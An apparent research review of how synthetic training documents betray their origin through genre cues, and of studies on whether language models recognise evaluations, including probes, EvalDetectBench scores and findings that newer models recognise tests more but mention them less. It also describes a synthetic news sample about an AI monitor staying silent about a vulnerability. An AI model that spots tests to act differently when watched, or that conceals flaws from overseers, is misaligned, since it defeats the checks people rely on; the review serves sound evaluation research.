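Nieth and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate human from machine text. One trained on a single register was more accurate than one trained on all five, so the signs of machine authorship differ between registers. This is the best evidence that a reader who knows the genre well could do better than one who looks only for general machine style. But the classifiers used counts of grammatical features, and a language model may judge documents by something else.

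According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues found that chat-trained models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. A classifier choosing between human authorship and six models was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. In the larger collections behind *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), models wrote the stock phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times and people wrote it 870 times. The phrase also appears in the first sentence of the Fibonacci universe context.

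A difference in frequency can be informative even in a document of about 500 words. Suppose that human reports of this length contain two participial clauses on average and machine reports six, and that the counts vary only by chance, following a Poisson distribution. A report with n such clauses is then 3ⁿe⁻⁴ times as likely to come from a machine as from a person. Six clauses multiply the odds of machine authorship by about 13, while three roughly halve them. The calculation overstates the evidence because it assumes that all human writers use these clauses at the same average rate. A journalist who uses them often would be misclassified in article after article.

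*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that prompting reduced some of these differences only marginally. In the Nieth experiment, giving the models up to three human examples usually helped only a little, although Llama 3.1 8B moved much closer to human writing in news and forum stories. The documents for the main SDF experiments came mostly from Claude 3.5 Haiku and none came from these seven models, so the exact frequencies may not carry over.

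### Forum posts

Many typical features of a forum thread come from its having several authors. People answer one part of a question and ignore the rest, refer to earlier threads without explaining them, disagree without settling anything, and wander off the subject. An SDF generator writes every post itself and has to make the key fact clear to a reader with no other context, so its threads are likely to be tidier, better explained and more agreeable than real ones, with posters who all write alike.

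There is little direct evidence for that expectation. Tice and colleagues do not include forum posts in their list of document types, and corpus studies mostly compare texts by single authors. The nearest evidence on turn-taking comes from speech. The models tested by Nieth and colleagues differed from humans much more in transcribed conversation than in how-to articles. All of the models' conversations were less "involved" than real ones, meaning they had fewer features such as contractions, "I" and "you", and more features typical of informational prose. They also varied more than real conversations, whereas in the other four registers machine texts tended to vary less than human ones.

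A loss of personal voice should be particularly noticeable in a forum. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when asked to make minimal edits, models removed 31–56% of the pronouns. This might matter little in a news report, because reporters seldom write about themselves. But someone asking a forum why a cake collapsed will normally write about "my oven" and what "I" did. Language models' general tendency to use fewer pronouns can therefore be a genre cue in forum posts.

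*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) examined the complexity of individual forum posts, but not how people reply to one another. It found the strongest associations between the spread of AI and the variance of linguistic complexity in Reddit posts and scientific preprints. If synthetic posts are unusually uniform, that would be visible only across many of them, because a single post of average complexity looks normal.

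Typing errors are probably a weak cue. Spelling correction removes many of them from human posts, and a generator can add them on request. Slang and contractions misled one of the experienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues.

### News articles

In news reports, a stylistic cue that suggests machine authorship for one publication can suggest human authorship for another. Nieth and colleagues found that models used more present participial clauses than BBC reporters. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found the opposite for text in the style of the *New York Times*, with 1,736 participial clauses in 25,000 human sentences and an average of 1,116 in machine samples of the same size. The studies used different models and counting methods, so their results may not conflict. But a detector that treated participles as a sign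 of machine authorship could do well on BBC reports and badly on *New York Times* articles.

Mistakes of form are more obvious. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 post, describes training on documents from Tice and colleagues' dataset and includes the opening of a supposed news article. The article's title begins "A News Feature on AI Safety Research" and mentions an AI monitor that stays silent about a vulnerability. The text then starts with the label "Abstract", as a paper would. The abstract summarises a controlled study and ends with an outline of the article: the events, the AI's reasons and the lessons for people who design safety measures.

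This short passage contains cues of several kinds.

- The title names its own genre, which is a cue of form. A newspaper may print a feature in a section called "Features", but it rarely puts the word in the title. The generator was probably repeating the type of document named in its prompt.
- The abstract is also a cue of form. Researchers use an abstract to decide whether they need to read a paper, whereas the opening of a feature has to make people want to read on.
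- "Untrusted monitoring" appears without an explanation. That is a cue of register in a general newspaper, though a newsletter for AI safety researchers might well use the term in the same way.
- The opening gives no names for the researchers, their employer or the AI, nor does it say when the study took place. These omissions are cues of content, because a reporter would normally supply such details.

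The vagueness can help a document pass as real, because a model can't notice that a laboratory is missing from everything else it has learned if the document never names the laboratory. The news article that Tice and colleagues published names a "NovaAI Safety Lab" in San Francisco and gives the date as July 2025, which are details a reader can check. Leaving out invented names removes this evidence but makes a news report less like a news report. Using a real laboratory would avoid both problems, but the model might know that the laboratory hadn't done what the article described.

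If a model has no information about an organisation named in a document, the organisation may be invented or may be too recent to appear in the training data. A model whose training data end in 2023 should have no information about a company founded in 2025, whether or not the company exists. It should have some about a famous institute that has published since the 1990s, so finding none suggests that the institute is invented.

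The NovaAI article also prints the labels "Headline:" and "Dateline:" before the headline and the place and date. Newspapers print these items without labels. The sources are unnamed "observers" and "experts", and the published extract quotes nobody. Most of the extract is about the AI's reasons for its decision, as the prompt required. A reporter would more likely have started with who ran the exercise and why it mattered, and have interviewed someone who disagreed.

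Some cues appear only when a reader compares several documents. OpenAI's post also includes the summary of an imaginary film, and Tice and colleagues published a research paper that seems to come from the same scenario. In the film summary, the news feature and the paper, an AI checks another AI's code. All three mention untrusted monitoring, deception and control, presumably because the prompt listed these topics. The phrase "untrusted monitoring" is odd in a film summary, and odder still in three genres with different readers. Tice and colleagues generated an average of about 2,800 documents per scenario for each of the two possible choices, so a model trained on them had many chances to encounter such overlaps.

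### Research papers

A paper's outline is easy to imitate. The sample paper from Tice and colleagues has a title, an abstract, an introduction and numbered sections, but the published extract cites no earlier work, reports no measurements and doesn't name the AI system studied. It narrates one decision, under headings such as "A Vigilant Watcher". Nieth and colleagues found a milder form of this narrative style in introductions to papers about language technology, where every model except Apertus 70B tended to write more narratively than the human authors.

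Having few citations is the best-supported sign that a paper is machine-written. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that dates were more common in human scientific writing than in machine text, because models write fewer references and often delete existing ones when asked to improve a draft. But even a statistical model that combined dates with many other features, including vocabulary and grammar, reached an AUROC of only 0.65, which means it would rank a random pair of one human and one machine text in the wrong order about a third of the time.

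A paper's references can also mark it as an imitation if a cited work doesn't exist, or exists but doesn't support the claim, as with the baking textbook. A person can check for both problems by looking up the work. A model in training can rely only on its memory, which will be good for famous papers and poor for obscure ones, so it is unlikely to detect an invented reference to an obscure paper.

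Real results are also uneven. A treatment may help one group of patients but not another, or improve one measure and leave a second unchanged. Whoever generates synthetic documents has a reason to leave out such complications, because they weaken support for the implanted fact. In the false account of Relyvrio, the committee votes unanimously, the drug slows decline by 37% and patients live 6.2 months longer. Real committees sometimes agree, so one unanimous vote doesn't prove that a document is synthetic. A long series of documents in which every trial succeeds and every expert agrees would be better evidence.

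The table lists the main cues with the evidence that they occur. Whether a language model uses any of them is a separate matter.

| Cue | Genre | Kind | Evidence that it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfilled placeholder | Any | Form | Present in unrevised drafts by Slocum and colleagues |
| Surprise at a supposedly familiar fact | Any | Register and content | Words of surprise far more common than in C4, according to Slocum and colleagues |
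| Headings that repeat the prompt | Any | Form | Published examples from Tice and colleagues |
| Frequent nominalisations | Any, as general machine style | Register | Nearly universal in the tests by Nieth and colleagues |
| Posters who agree and explain everything | Forum | Form and content | Plausible but not measured |
| Few first-person pronouns | Forum | Register | Measured in essays, not threads |
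| Abstract, or a label such as "Headline:" | News | Form | Published examples from OpenAI and Tice and colleagues |
| Unnamed researchers and witnesses | News | Content | The same examples |
| Important institution with no other trace | News and papers | Wider record | Follows from inventing the institution |
| Few or no references | Papers | Form | Comparison in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* |
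| Results that all point the same way | Papers | Content | Individual examples only |

The examples from Tice and colleagues probably make imitations look easier to spot than they usually are. They wanted to change how a model behaves, and did not ask for convincing news articles in their prompt. A developer who wanted convincing articles could add one sentence to the prompt forbidding abstracts in them.

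### Which cues affect a model's verdict

A difference between two collections shows only that a cue is available. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Llama 3.3 was poor at judging who had written a text, although the frequencies of grammatical features clearly differ between human and machine writing. A model may fail to use a strong cue, or may base its judgement on a feature nobody has counted.

One way to identify these features is to ask models for their reasons. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons models gave for suspecting a test. Versions that reasoned at length before answering mentioned "textbook comprehensiveness" and an "unusually structured specification", whereas versions that answered directly tended to explain the same features away as plausible in real life. The two quoted remarks sound like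 observations about genre, since a real request for help with a program is rarely comprehensive.

But a model's stated reason may have had no effect on its answer. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 sometimes cited old dates as a reason, yet changing the dates hardly affected its verdicts. That experiment changed only the dates, and the other cues need the same kind of test. Dates are a content cue, however, so the result doesn't show whether abstracts or missing pronouns affect a model's verdicts.

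Baek and colleagues ran the closest experiment on style. They had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, with one paragraph in each pair in the style of an AI researcher and the other in the style of an ordinary user, and attached them to programming questions. In this task, the researcher's style raised the probability that a model would classify the interaction as an evaluation by 13% to 27%.

The experiment can't show which aspect of style was responsible, because the researcher's paragraphs differed in five ways at once: technical vocabulary, long sentences, references to earlier work, more rigorous detail and citation markers. The two sample paragraphs in the paper are also about different subjects, encryption keys and reactions to a product launch. If most pairs differ in subject, that may have contributed to the result. GPT-5 wrote both versions, so the effect does not come from one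 being written by a human. The models were judging whether they were in a test, not whether a document was synthetic.

Slocum and colleagues edited features of SDF documents separately, but they measured whether models believed the implanted fact, not whether they found one version more suspicious than another. Belief was about the same whether the people and institutions in the documents were real and well known, fictional but believable, or left out. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but this edit was less precise and often made the documents more generic. The ratings after successive rounds of revision don't isolate the effect of any one feature, because each round could change many together.

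No published study appears to have separated the effect of genre cues on a model's verdict from that of general machine style. The corpus studies show that both exist, and the experiment by Baek and colleagues shows that a mixture of stylistic features can affect a related judgement. It is still unknown whether a model would be more likely to judge a news report synthetic because it had an abstract.

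### A minimal-pair test

Linguists often study a feature by comparing a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in that feature. The same method would work for documents. The researcher would change one feature of the genre and keep the facts and the generating model the same.

1. Choose an event that could appear in either a newspaper or a journal, such as the result of a medical trial. Have one model write a news report and a research paper about it from the same list of facts.
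2. Make two versions of each document. In one version the opening paragraph has the label "Abstract". In the other the paragraph is identical but has no label.
3. Show each version to the judging model in a separate conversation, ask whether a language model wrote it, and record the probability p that it gives to "yes".
4. Repeat this with many events and several generating models.

The effect of the label on one document is the change in the log odds:

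D = log [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log [p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

where p₁ is the probability with the label and p₀ the probability without it. The part of the effect that depends on genre is

G = D(news) − D(paper).

If the judge associates abstracts with machine text in general, the label should raise suspicion about equally in both genres, and G should be near zero. If the judge responds to the misfit, the label should raise suspicion much more in the news report. In an invented example, the label raises the probability from 30% to 60% for the news report and from 40% to 50% for the paper. The odds then rise by a factor of 3.5 for the news report and 1.5 for the paper. The ratio of these factors is about 2.3, which corresponds to a G of about 0.85.

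Any label might look odd in a news report, so the test needs a control. A third version could use "In brief", which many news sites print above a summary. If "In brief" raised as much suspicion as "Abstract", the judge would be reacting to labels in general, not to the convention borrowed from academic papers.

The same comparison would work for other cues. A researcher could insert "surprisingly" before the oven temperature in a recipe and before the main result in a report of a discovery. Removing "I" and "my" should matter more in a forum post than in a paper. Features such as disagreement are harder to isolate, because adding an argument to a thread changes its content and length. A researcher could instead replace a helpful reply with one of the same length that contains the same facts but answers a slightly different question.

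A program or a person should make the edits wherever possible, because a language model that rewrites the whole document to add one feature may introduce its own habits throughout. The rewriting experiment in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* shows that even an edit that preserves meaning may change too much. In 87% of its comparisons, the original and rewritten texts had a similarity in meaning above 0.95, yet the models were free to change the wording anywhere.

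Researchers should add cues to natural documents as well as remove them from synthetic ones, because a synthetic document may contain a dozen cues. If a judge already gives a document a 98% chance of being synthetic, removing the abstract may hardly change that estimate, even if the abstract alone would have been sufficient evidence. Researchers could, for instance, put "Abstract" above the first paragraph of a real news report from before 2022. The report would contain few other cues, so the effect of the added one would be easier to see.

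## What models' recognition of evaluation transcripts shows

Researchers have not yet tested the cues in synthetic documents one at a time, but they have much more thoroughly studied the similar question of whether models can recognise tests. They show a model a transcript of a conversation or tool-use session and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Developers care about the answer because a model that recognises a test might behave differently in it. Some tests present a made-up user with a made-up problem, so a model may recognise them by the same kinds of mistake that show that a forum thread is made up.

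### Asking whether a transcript comes from a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) was the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise evaluation transcripts. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), the study tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and the best AUROC was 0.83. For agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task with tools, the best was 0.95. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human score as about 0.92, so people were still better than models overall.

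*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models' judgements also correlated strongly with people's. It lists some signs of a test that Needham and colleagues identified: vocabulary specific to evaluations, a tool for submitting answers, and unusually formal exchanges.

Needham and colleagues put the same five closed questions to every model. They had chosen these from a pool of 28 for their performance and cost with GPT-4.1, so the questions may not have suited other models. EvalDetectBench, the most recent measurement, uses questions chosen separately for each model. Its 746 transcripts consist of 413 from evaluations (315 chats and 98 agentic sessions) and 333 from deployment, or real use (188 chats and 145 agentic sessions). The evaluation transcripts come from 29 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.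 Most of the agentic deployment transcripts are coding sessions that programmers had published. Each model acts as a judge in a four-step procedure.

1. Run the judge on the agentic benchmarks to collect new evaluation transcripts, so that they show its own behaviour and not another model's.
2. Ask it 20 questions about each transcript in a sample of about a fifth of the collection. Seventeen ask directly about testing or real use. Three are indirect, such as whether the exchange seems to have arisen naturally.
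3. Try every combination of up to five questions, 21,699 in all, and keep the one with the highest AUROC on the sample.
4. Score each transcript by the share of the chosen questions that the judge answers with "evaluation":

P(eval) = (v₁ + … + v_K) / K,

where K is the number of chosen questions and v is 1 for "evaluation" and 0 for "deployment".

| Judge | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 |
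| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 |
| Four open-weight models | 0.78–0.81 |

For each of the three companies, the newest model scored highest. All the judges came out before April 2026, so today's strongest models may do better.

AUROC doesn't measure how often the judges mistook real use for a test. In a side experiment with two questions, Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, and the average score was about 0.5. The judges therefore answered "evaluation" about half the time when the right answer was "deployment". They could still rank transcripts fairly well because they gave higher scores to most tests. Llama 3.3 showed a similar bias when it labelled most human and machine texts as machine-written.

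Li and colleagues don't give separate scores for chats and agentic sessions, but the mix of the two affects the overall score. Chats make up 76% of the evaluation transcripts and 56% of the deployment ones, so a detector that called every chat a test and every agentic session real use would have an AUROC of (0.76 + 1 − 0.56) / 2, or about 0.60. This shortcut can't account for the best scores on its own, but it could contribute to them.

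### How the question changes the verdict

Choosing questions separately for each judge raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with using the five fixed questions, although three of the six judges examined did not improve. With 21,699 combinations of questions, some would score well on the sample by luck. Li and colleagues checked for this in a smaller trial, using transcripts they had not used to choose the questions. Sonnet 4.6 still reached an AUROC of 0.91, and Opus 4.6 reached 0.90.

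One question apparently asks whether the exchange mainly benefits someone who needs a task done or someone assessing the model. It was in the best set for five of six judges, but it worked no better than guessing for GPT-5.4. A low score from a single question can therefore reflect a poor match between the question and the model.

GPT-5.4's answers also depended on the question. The benchmarks SWE-bench (software repairs) and GDPval (professional tasks) resemble real work. GPT-5.4 almost always chose a practical task over a measurement of performance when asked about the motive behind these transcripts, but nearly always chose a benchmark when asked about their origin. Both answers are defensible, since a practical task can be used as a test. The ratings of training documents by Slocum and colleagues may have depended on the wording of the question in the same way.

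In one GDPval task, the user asks for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and adds that the final message will be graded. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the remark about grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 also considered the remark but classed the request as practical, on the grounds that real work has review criteria too.

### How the replying model's style affects the verdict

If one model answered the tests in a collection and another answered the real conversations, a judge can tell the tests from the conversations by recognising the models' styles. Li and colleagues collect new transcripts partly to avoid this.

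The experiment to measure the effect used real coding sessions by six models. Each of the six judged all the sessions, with about 50 for each pairing of judge and model. None of the sessions was a test, so which model wrote the replies should have made no difference, but it explained 11.25% of the variance in scores. Every judge, including those from OpenAI and Google, rated the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Judges scored sessions by models from their own company almost the same as other sessions (0.498 against 0.521), so they were not simply favouring their own style.

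The difference might have come from the users, since people may bring different problems to different models. Li and colleagues therefore cut each session down to the user's first message and the model's first reply. Sessions with GPT-5.4 then averaged 0.72 and sessions with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.57. When the judge's own reply replaced the model's, the averages were 0.41 and 0.49. The requests to Opus 4.5 thus looked slightly more like tests, but its replies more than offset this. In longer sessions, the original model still explained about 10% of the variance even after the judge had rewritten the last nine messages.

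This is the best evidence from the transcript research that a generator's style can affect judgements about a text's purpose. The style here contained no information about purpose, yet it shifted the judges' answers. Similarly, one generator's synthetic documents might look more synthetic than another's even if both imitate their genres equally well. The main SDF experiments can't show whether this happens because most of their documents came from a single generator.

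Li and colleagues also propose a correction for collections with replies by many models. They rescale the deployment scores so that each group, such as chats with OpenAI models, has the same average and spread, then blend the result into the original score with a weight of 10%. The correction raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, but the gain may be weak evidence about bias. With at most five yes-or-no questions, any two different original scores are at least 0.2 apart, so an adjustment this small will hardly ever reverse their order. It changes the AUROC mainly by breaking ties. For example, if a real conversation and a test both score 1, lowering the conversation to 0.97 turns a half-correct pair into a correct one, even if the reason for lowering it was unrelated to that conversation. The uncorrected scores in the table are therefore a safer guide.

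### What probes find in the activations

A question about testing might itself trigger the recognition it is meant to measure. Probes avoid this problem because researchers can apply them to prompts that don't mention testing. In July 2025, Nguyen and colleagues published a study of Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in the main SDF experiments. They built their preferred probe from pairs of exchanges in which a user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. They used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as the probe's direction, then applied the probe to a separate set of test prompts and real prompts.

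The probe had an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517, so none of these explains the result. But the researchers picked the best of 80 layers by its score on the same collection, which probably makes 0.816 a little too high.

The probe was also applied to four sets of prompts from research on deception, and classed 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of them as test-like. The 37% set has short entries about lifelike situations. The probe also misclassified some genuine user requests that looked like benchmark questions, such as one to find the three least common values in a list of numbers. Its classifications seem to have depended more on whether a prompt resembled a test than on whether anyone was testing the model.

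Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, extended this work in August 2026 to six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that gave the same task, with one prompt stating that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The probe direction at layer ℓ was

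v = average of (h_user − h_evaluator),

where h is the list of activations at the last token of each prompt. They tested the probes on 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and 100 from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model.

The probe scored below 0.5 at several other layers, especially in the Olmo models. In Nemotron, the largest model, a version of the probe that averaged over all tokens scored about 0.3 on MASK in the middle layers. A score of 0.3 separates the groups as well as 0.7 would, but in reverse, so the direction that indicated a test on two other benchmarks indicated real use on MASK. A direction that encoded testing in general shouldn't reverse, so these activations probably reflect other differences between the collections as well.

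Olmo's developers have published versions of the model from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could see when the distinction appears. The base models, trained only to predict text, already separated the two kinds of prompt. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers to users' requests, improved the separation significantly, and later training changed it little. The probe directions also changed mainly during supervised fine-tuning. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.72 between the base and fine-tuned versions of the smaller Olmo model and 0.83 for the larger one. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, it was at least 0.998 between any two versions.

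### When a probe detects the layout instead of the purpose

Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat and MASK differ in topic, style and length as well as purpose. They point out that their 16 pairs held style and content fixed, which makes the probe less likely to have learned such features. But the probe's score still comes from comparing two collections, and a direction can respond to topics that were not used to build it. Comparing SDF documents with C4 pages raises the same difficulty.

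Devbunova tested how much layout matters, using Llama 3.1 8B and four groups of prompts. The first group contained multiple-choice and mathematics questions from benchmarks, and the second contained ordinary messages from users. For the third, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote users' messages as benchmark questions, for instance by adding four answer options. The fourth contained the opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual benchmark, which look like casual conversation.

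The standard probe was trained only on length-matched benchmark questions and user messages. The paired probe was trained on all four groups, labelled by source rather than layout. The table shows the share of each group that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
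| User messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the format of benchmark questions. It flagged nearly all of the users' own requests when they were put in that format, but almost none when DeepSeek-V3 gave them a formal academic tone without changing their layout.

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying distinction between testing and real use, but it may instead have learned to recognise each of the four groups of prompts it was trained on. The 100% and 7.2% come from new prompts in those same groups. For example, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the rewritten messages, and a probe could separate them from real benchmark questions by their machine-written style. Perfect recognition is also suspicious because nothing in the first line of a casual dialogue reveals that it belongs to a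 benchmark. Both probes classed all 920 prompts from two benchmarks of harmful requests as real use.

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign when it recognised a test. In one benchmark, all the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted whether the model would print the sign, with an AUROC of 0.973. A probe that reads the model's activations at this point can therefore score almost perfectly by detecting the word, without detecting anything about testing.

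The labels can be doubtful too. The deployment half of EvalDetectBench includes 20 prompts that people wrote to provoke bad behaviour from a model, which is a form of testing. Prompts from the Real Toxicity Prompts collection appear in both halves, so a judge that gives similar prompts the same answer will be wrong about some of them, however well it recognises evaluations.

### Recognition that models do not mention

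A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues sampled three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts from their six models and had GPT-5.4 score them for signs that the model thought it was being tested. GPT-5.4 found no sign in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, and in 99.8% of Nemotron's. Most of the rest contained only vague hints, such as a remark that the user might be testing the model's consistency.

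Such counts depend on the scoring instructions. Under a second set of instructions, which defined only the ends of a 0–100 scale, 57–67% of the outputs of Olmo models after supervised fine-tuning scored above zero. The researchers read 80 outputs that scored high under these instructions and zero under the original ones. Only four mentioned testing, and most of the others just discussed the role the prompt had assigned, such as a manager told to hide the reason for a shop's closure. The lower figures from the original instructions are therefore more believable.

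The probe scores hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The absolute correlation stayed below 0.19 across all models and layers, and a random direction did about as well. Heidari and colleagues then added the probe direction to the activations of four models while the models generated text. In the three models that responded clearly, pushing towards "evaluator" raised the average score for mentioning a test by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes, even though the probe scores are poor predictors.

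A newer version of a model can identify more evaluations when asked but mention them less often without being asked. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The share in which the model mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only these unprompted remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware of tests.

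The section sign lets researchers measure whether a model recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. Donnelly and colleagues first taught the rule through SDF, then trained the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. When they told the model that it was one of the invented company's models, it printed the sign for 99.7% of multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, 5% of harmful requests from a safety benchmark and 14.8% of WildChat conversations. Telling it that the interaction was not an evaluation cut the rate below 1% on every collection tested. MMLU's layout had not changed, so layout alone did not determine whether the model printed the sign. However, the second stage of training kept only tests that had produced the sign and conversations that had not, which may have made the model more sensitive to test-like layouts.

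Donnelly and colleagues then used the sign to check whether probes could tell which prompts the model had treated as tests. One probe was based on 16 contrasting pairs from the earlier research that Heidari and colleagues also used. Its median AUROC over four collections was 0.485, no better than chance, and the best of ten probes reached 0.661. A probe can thus separate two collections of prompts quite well and still fail to identify which prompts a model treated as tests. The sign is a trained output, so it may miss some cases of recognition, but it is a more direct measure of recognition than a label based on a prompt's source.

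### Which features lead to a verdict of "test"

The remark about grading in the spreadsheet task is a genre cue, because a client who needs a spreadsheet would not normally mention grading. A tool for submitting answers is another if the task is supposed to be ordinary office work.

A multiple-choice exam question is a real exam question and isn't presented as a message from someone who needs help, so a model that recognises it has identified a genre rather than caught a failed imitation. Much of the apparent success at recognising tests comes from such cases. In the section-sign experiment, the sign was associated with prompts where the original model had remarked on a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), and had a slightly negative association with prompts where that model had suspected that someone wanted to evaluate its behaviour (−0.09). The trained model thus responded to how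 a question looked and hardly at all to how improbable a request was.

Formal tone had almost no effect on Devbunova's standard probe, whereas Baek and colleagues found that a researcher's writing style made models much more likely to answer that they were in an evaluation. These results are compatible because the probe was trained on groups that differed sharply in layout, so it could distinguish them with little use of tone. Its result therefore doesn't show that tone has no effect on the model's answers. The researcher's style also included citations and technical vocabulary, which a merely formal rewrite might lack.

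Register and context can outweigh a direct statement that a model is in deployment. When a system prompt included such a statement, Baek and colleagues found that the probability of an "evaluation" verdict was still between 15% and 55%, depending on the model and the writing style. In a separate test with the same kind of system prompt, versions of three models that reasoned before answering detected evaluations at rates 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points higher than versions that answered directly. Weak cues may therefore have more effect when a model can reason about them together.

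EvalDetectBench provides a little evidence about naturalness. The question about whether an exchange arose naturally was in the best set for four of the six judges, although it doesn't mention evaluation. It covers spontaneous phrasing, informal tone and follow-ups that react to earlier replies, which a generator of forum threads would also have to imitate. But the result doesn't show that any one of these features matters, because the question combines them and a judge may answer it from an overall impression that the transcript is a test.

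Studies of transcripts show that layout and style can change whether a model judges an interaction to be a test. This supports the idea that models could use genre cues in documents, but the studies do not estimate how much they do. No study of transcripts has isolated the effect of a single mismatch between form and claimed genre.

### How far the comparison extends to training documents

The best comparison for a synthetic document is a test designed to look like real use, such as Petri in EvalDetectBench. In Petri, one model plays the user and leads the model being tested through an invented situation. Of the 13 benchmarks in the detailed analysis, Petri was the hardest for the three strongest judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to recognise, with an average score of about 0.83. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored it above 0.9, and GPT-5.4 about 0.62. So imitating real use made some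 difference, but most of the judges' answers still identified these transcripts as tests.

The high score may not carry over to documents. Petri's invented user has to respond to a model that may behave unexpectedly, and in each turn it may write something a real user would not. The generator of a synthetic news report controls the whole text and can revise it before anyone else reads it. But synthetic documents may be easier to recognise in another way, because an SDF corpus contains tens of thousands that support the same claim, whereas a judge in EvalDetectBench sees one transcript at a time.

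Benchmarks such as MMLU are also public, and people discuss them at length in papers and on websites that developers collect for training. A model may therefore recognise a benchmark's format, or even a particular question, from memory. It can't remember the contents of new documents about an invented claim, although papers about SDF do describe the method. The transcript scores therefore probably overstate how well the same models would recognise a new synthetic corpus.

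Tests also differ from SDF in that the model has to answer or act, and can first consider whether the situation is real. During SDF the model produces no answer, action or reasoning in which it could remark that a report looks fake, so the lack of such remarks is not evidence that it failed to notice. If tests are a guide, remarks after training would also be an unreliable measure of whether it noticed.

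Training on text prediction alone may be enough for a model to encode where a text comes from. The base Olmo models had received no training on conversations, but their activations separated benchmark prompts from users' messages. The separation may have come partly from topic or style, which help a model predict the next token. A model could likewise encode differences between synthetic and natural news reports without having learned to describe them.

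Researchers could adapt Devbunova's design to documents by varying origin and genre independently. They would train a probe on synthetic and natural forum threads about the same events, then test it on natural news reports and synthetic ones from a different generator. If the probe still separated synthetic from natural reports, neither thread layout nor patterns specific to one generator could explain the result. The researchers would record the model's activations as it processed each document, with no question about the document's origin in the context.

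Li and colleagues treat a model's performance when asked about a transcript as an upper limit on its awareness of tests, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This is reasonable for awareness that a model reasons about and acts on, but not for information that affects only its predictions. For example, GPT-2's perplexity separated human from machine text far better than TinyLlama's answers did. A model's predictions during training may therefore reflect differences between synthetic and real documents that its answers don't reveal.

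## Whether recognising a document changes what a model learns from it

In several training experiments, Slocum and colleagues varied how recognisable the synthetic documents were. In the most extreme experiments, the documents contained explicit statements that they were fake.

### Documents with a warning at the top

One version of the synthetic documents began with a one-sentence warning that the document was synthetic and that someone had put it in the training data to make models believe something false. A longer warning also summarised the universe context and identified its untrue parts. A third, meant to be hard to overlook, described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". After training, the researchers questioned the models without any warning in the prompt.

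The warnings weakened belief only in the claims that Slocum and colleagues class as egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on belief in false accounts of recent events or subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The more conspicuous warnings worked no better than the plain one. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models on synthetic conversations and put the warning at the start of the user's message or the assistant's reply.

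The models could identify the warnings when asked. An explicit warning is much stronger evidence than an abstract in a news report or a shortage of pronouns in a forum post, so if a warning hardly reduces what a model learns from a plausible document, a genre cue should reduce it even less.

That inference is reasonable, but the result may have more to do with the make-up of the training data than with how models treat documents they recognise. Nothing in the data penalised a model for believing the claim when no warning was present. Suppose that a model's log odds of completing a sentence about cakes with "450°F" are a + bt, where t is 1 if there is a warning and 0 if there isn't. The loss on that completion is

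L = −log σ(a + bt), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

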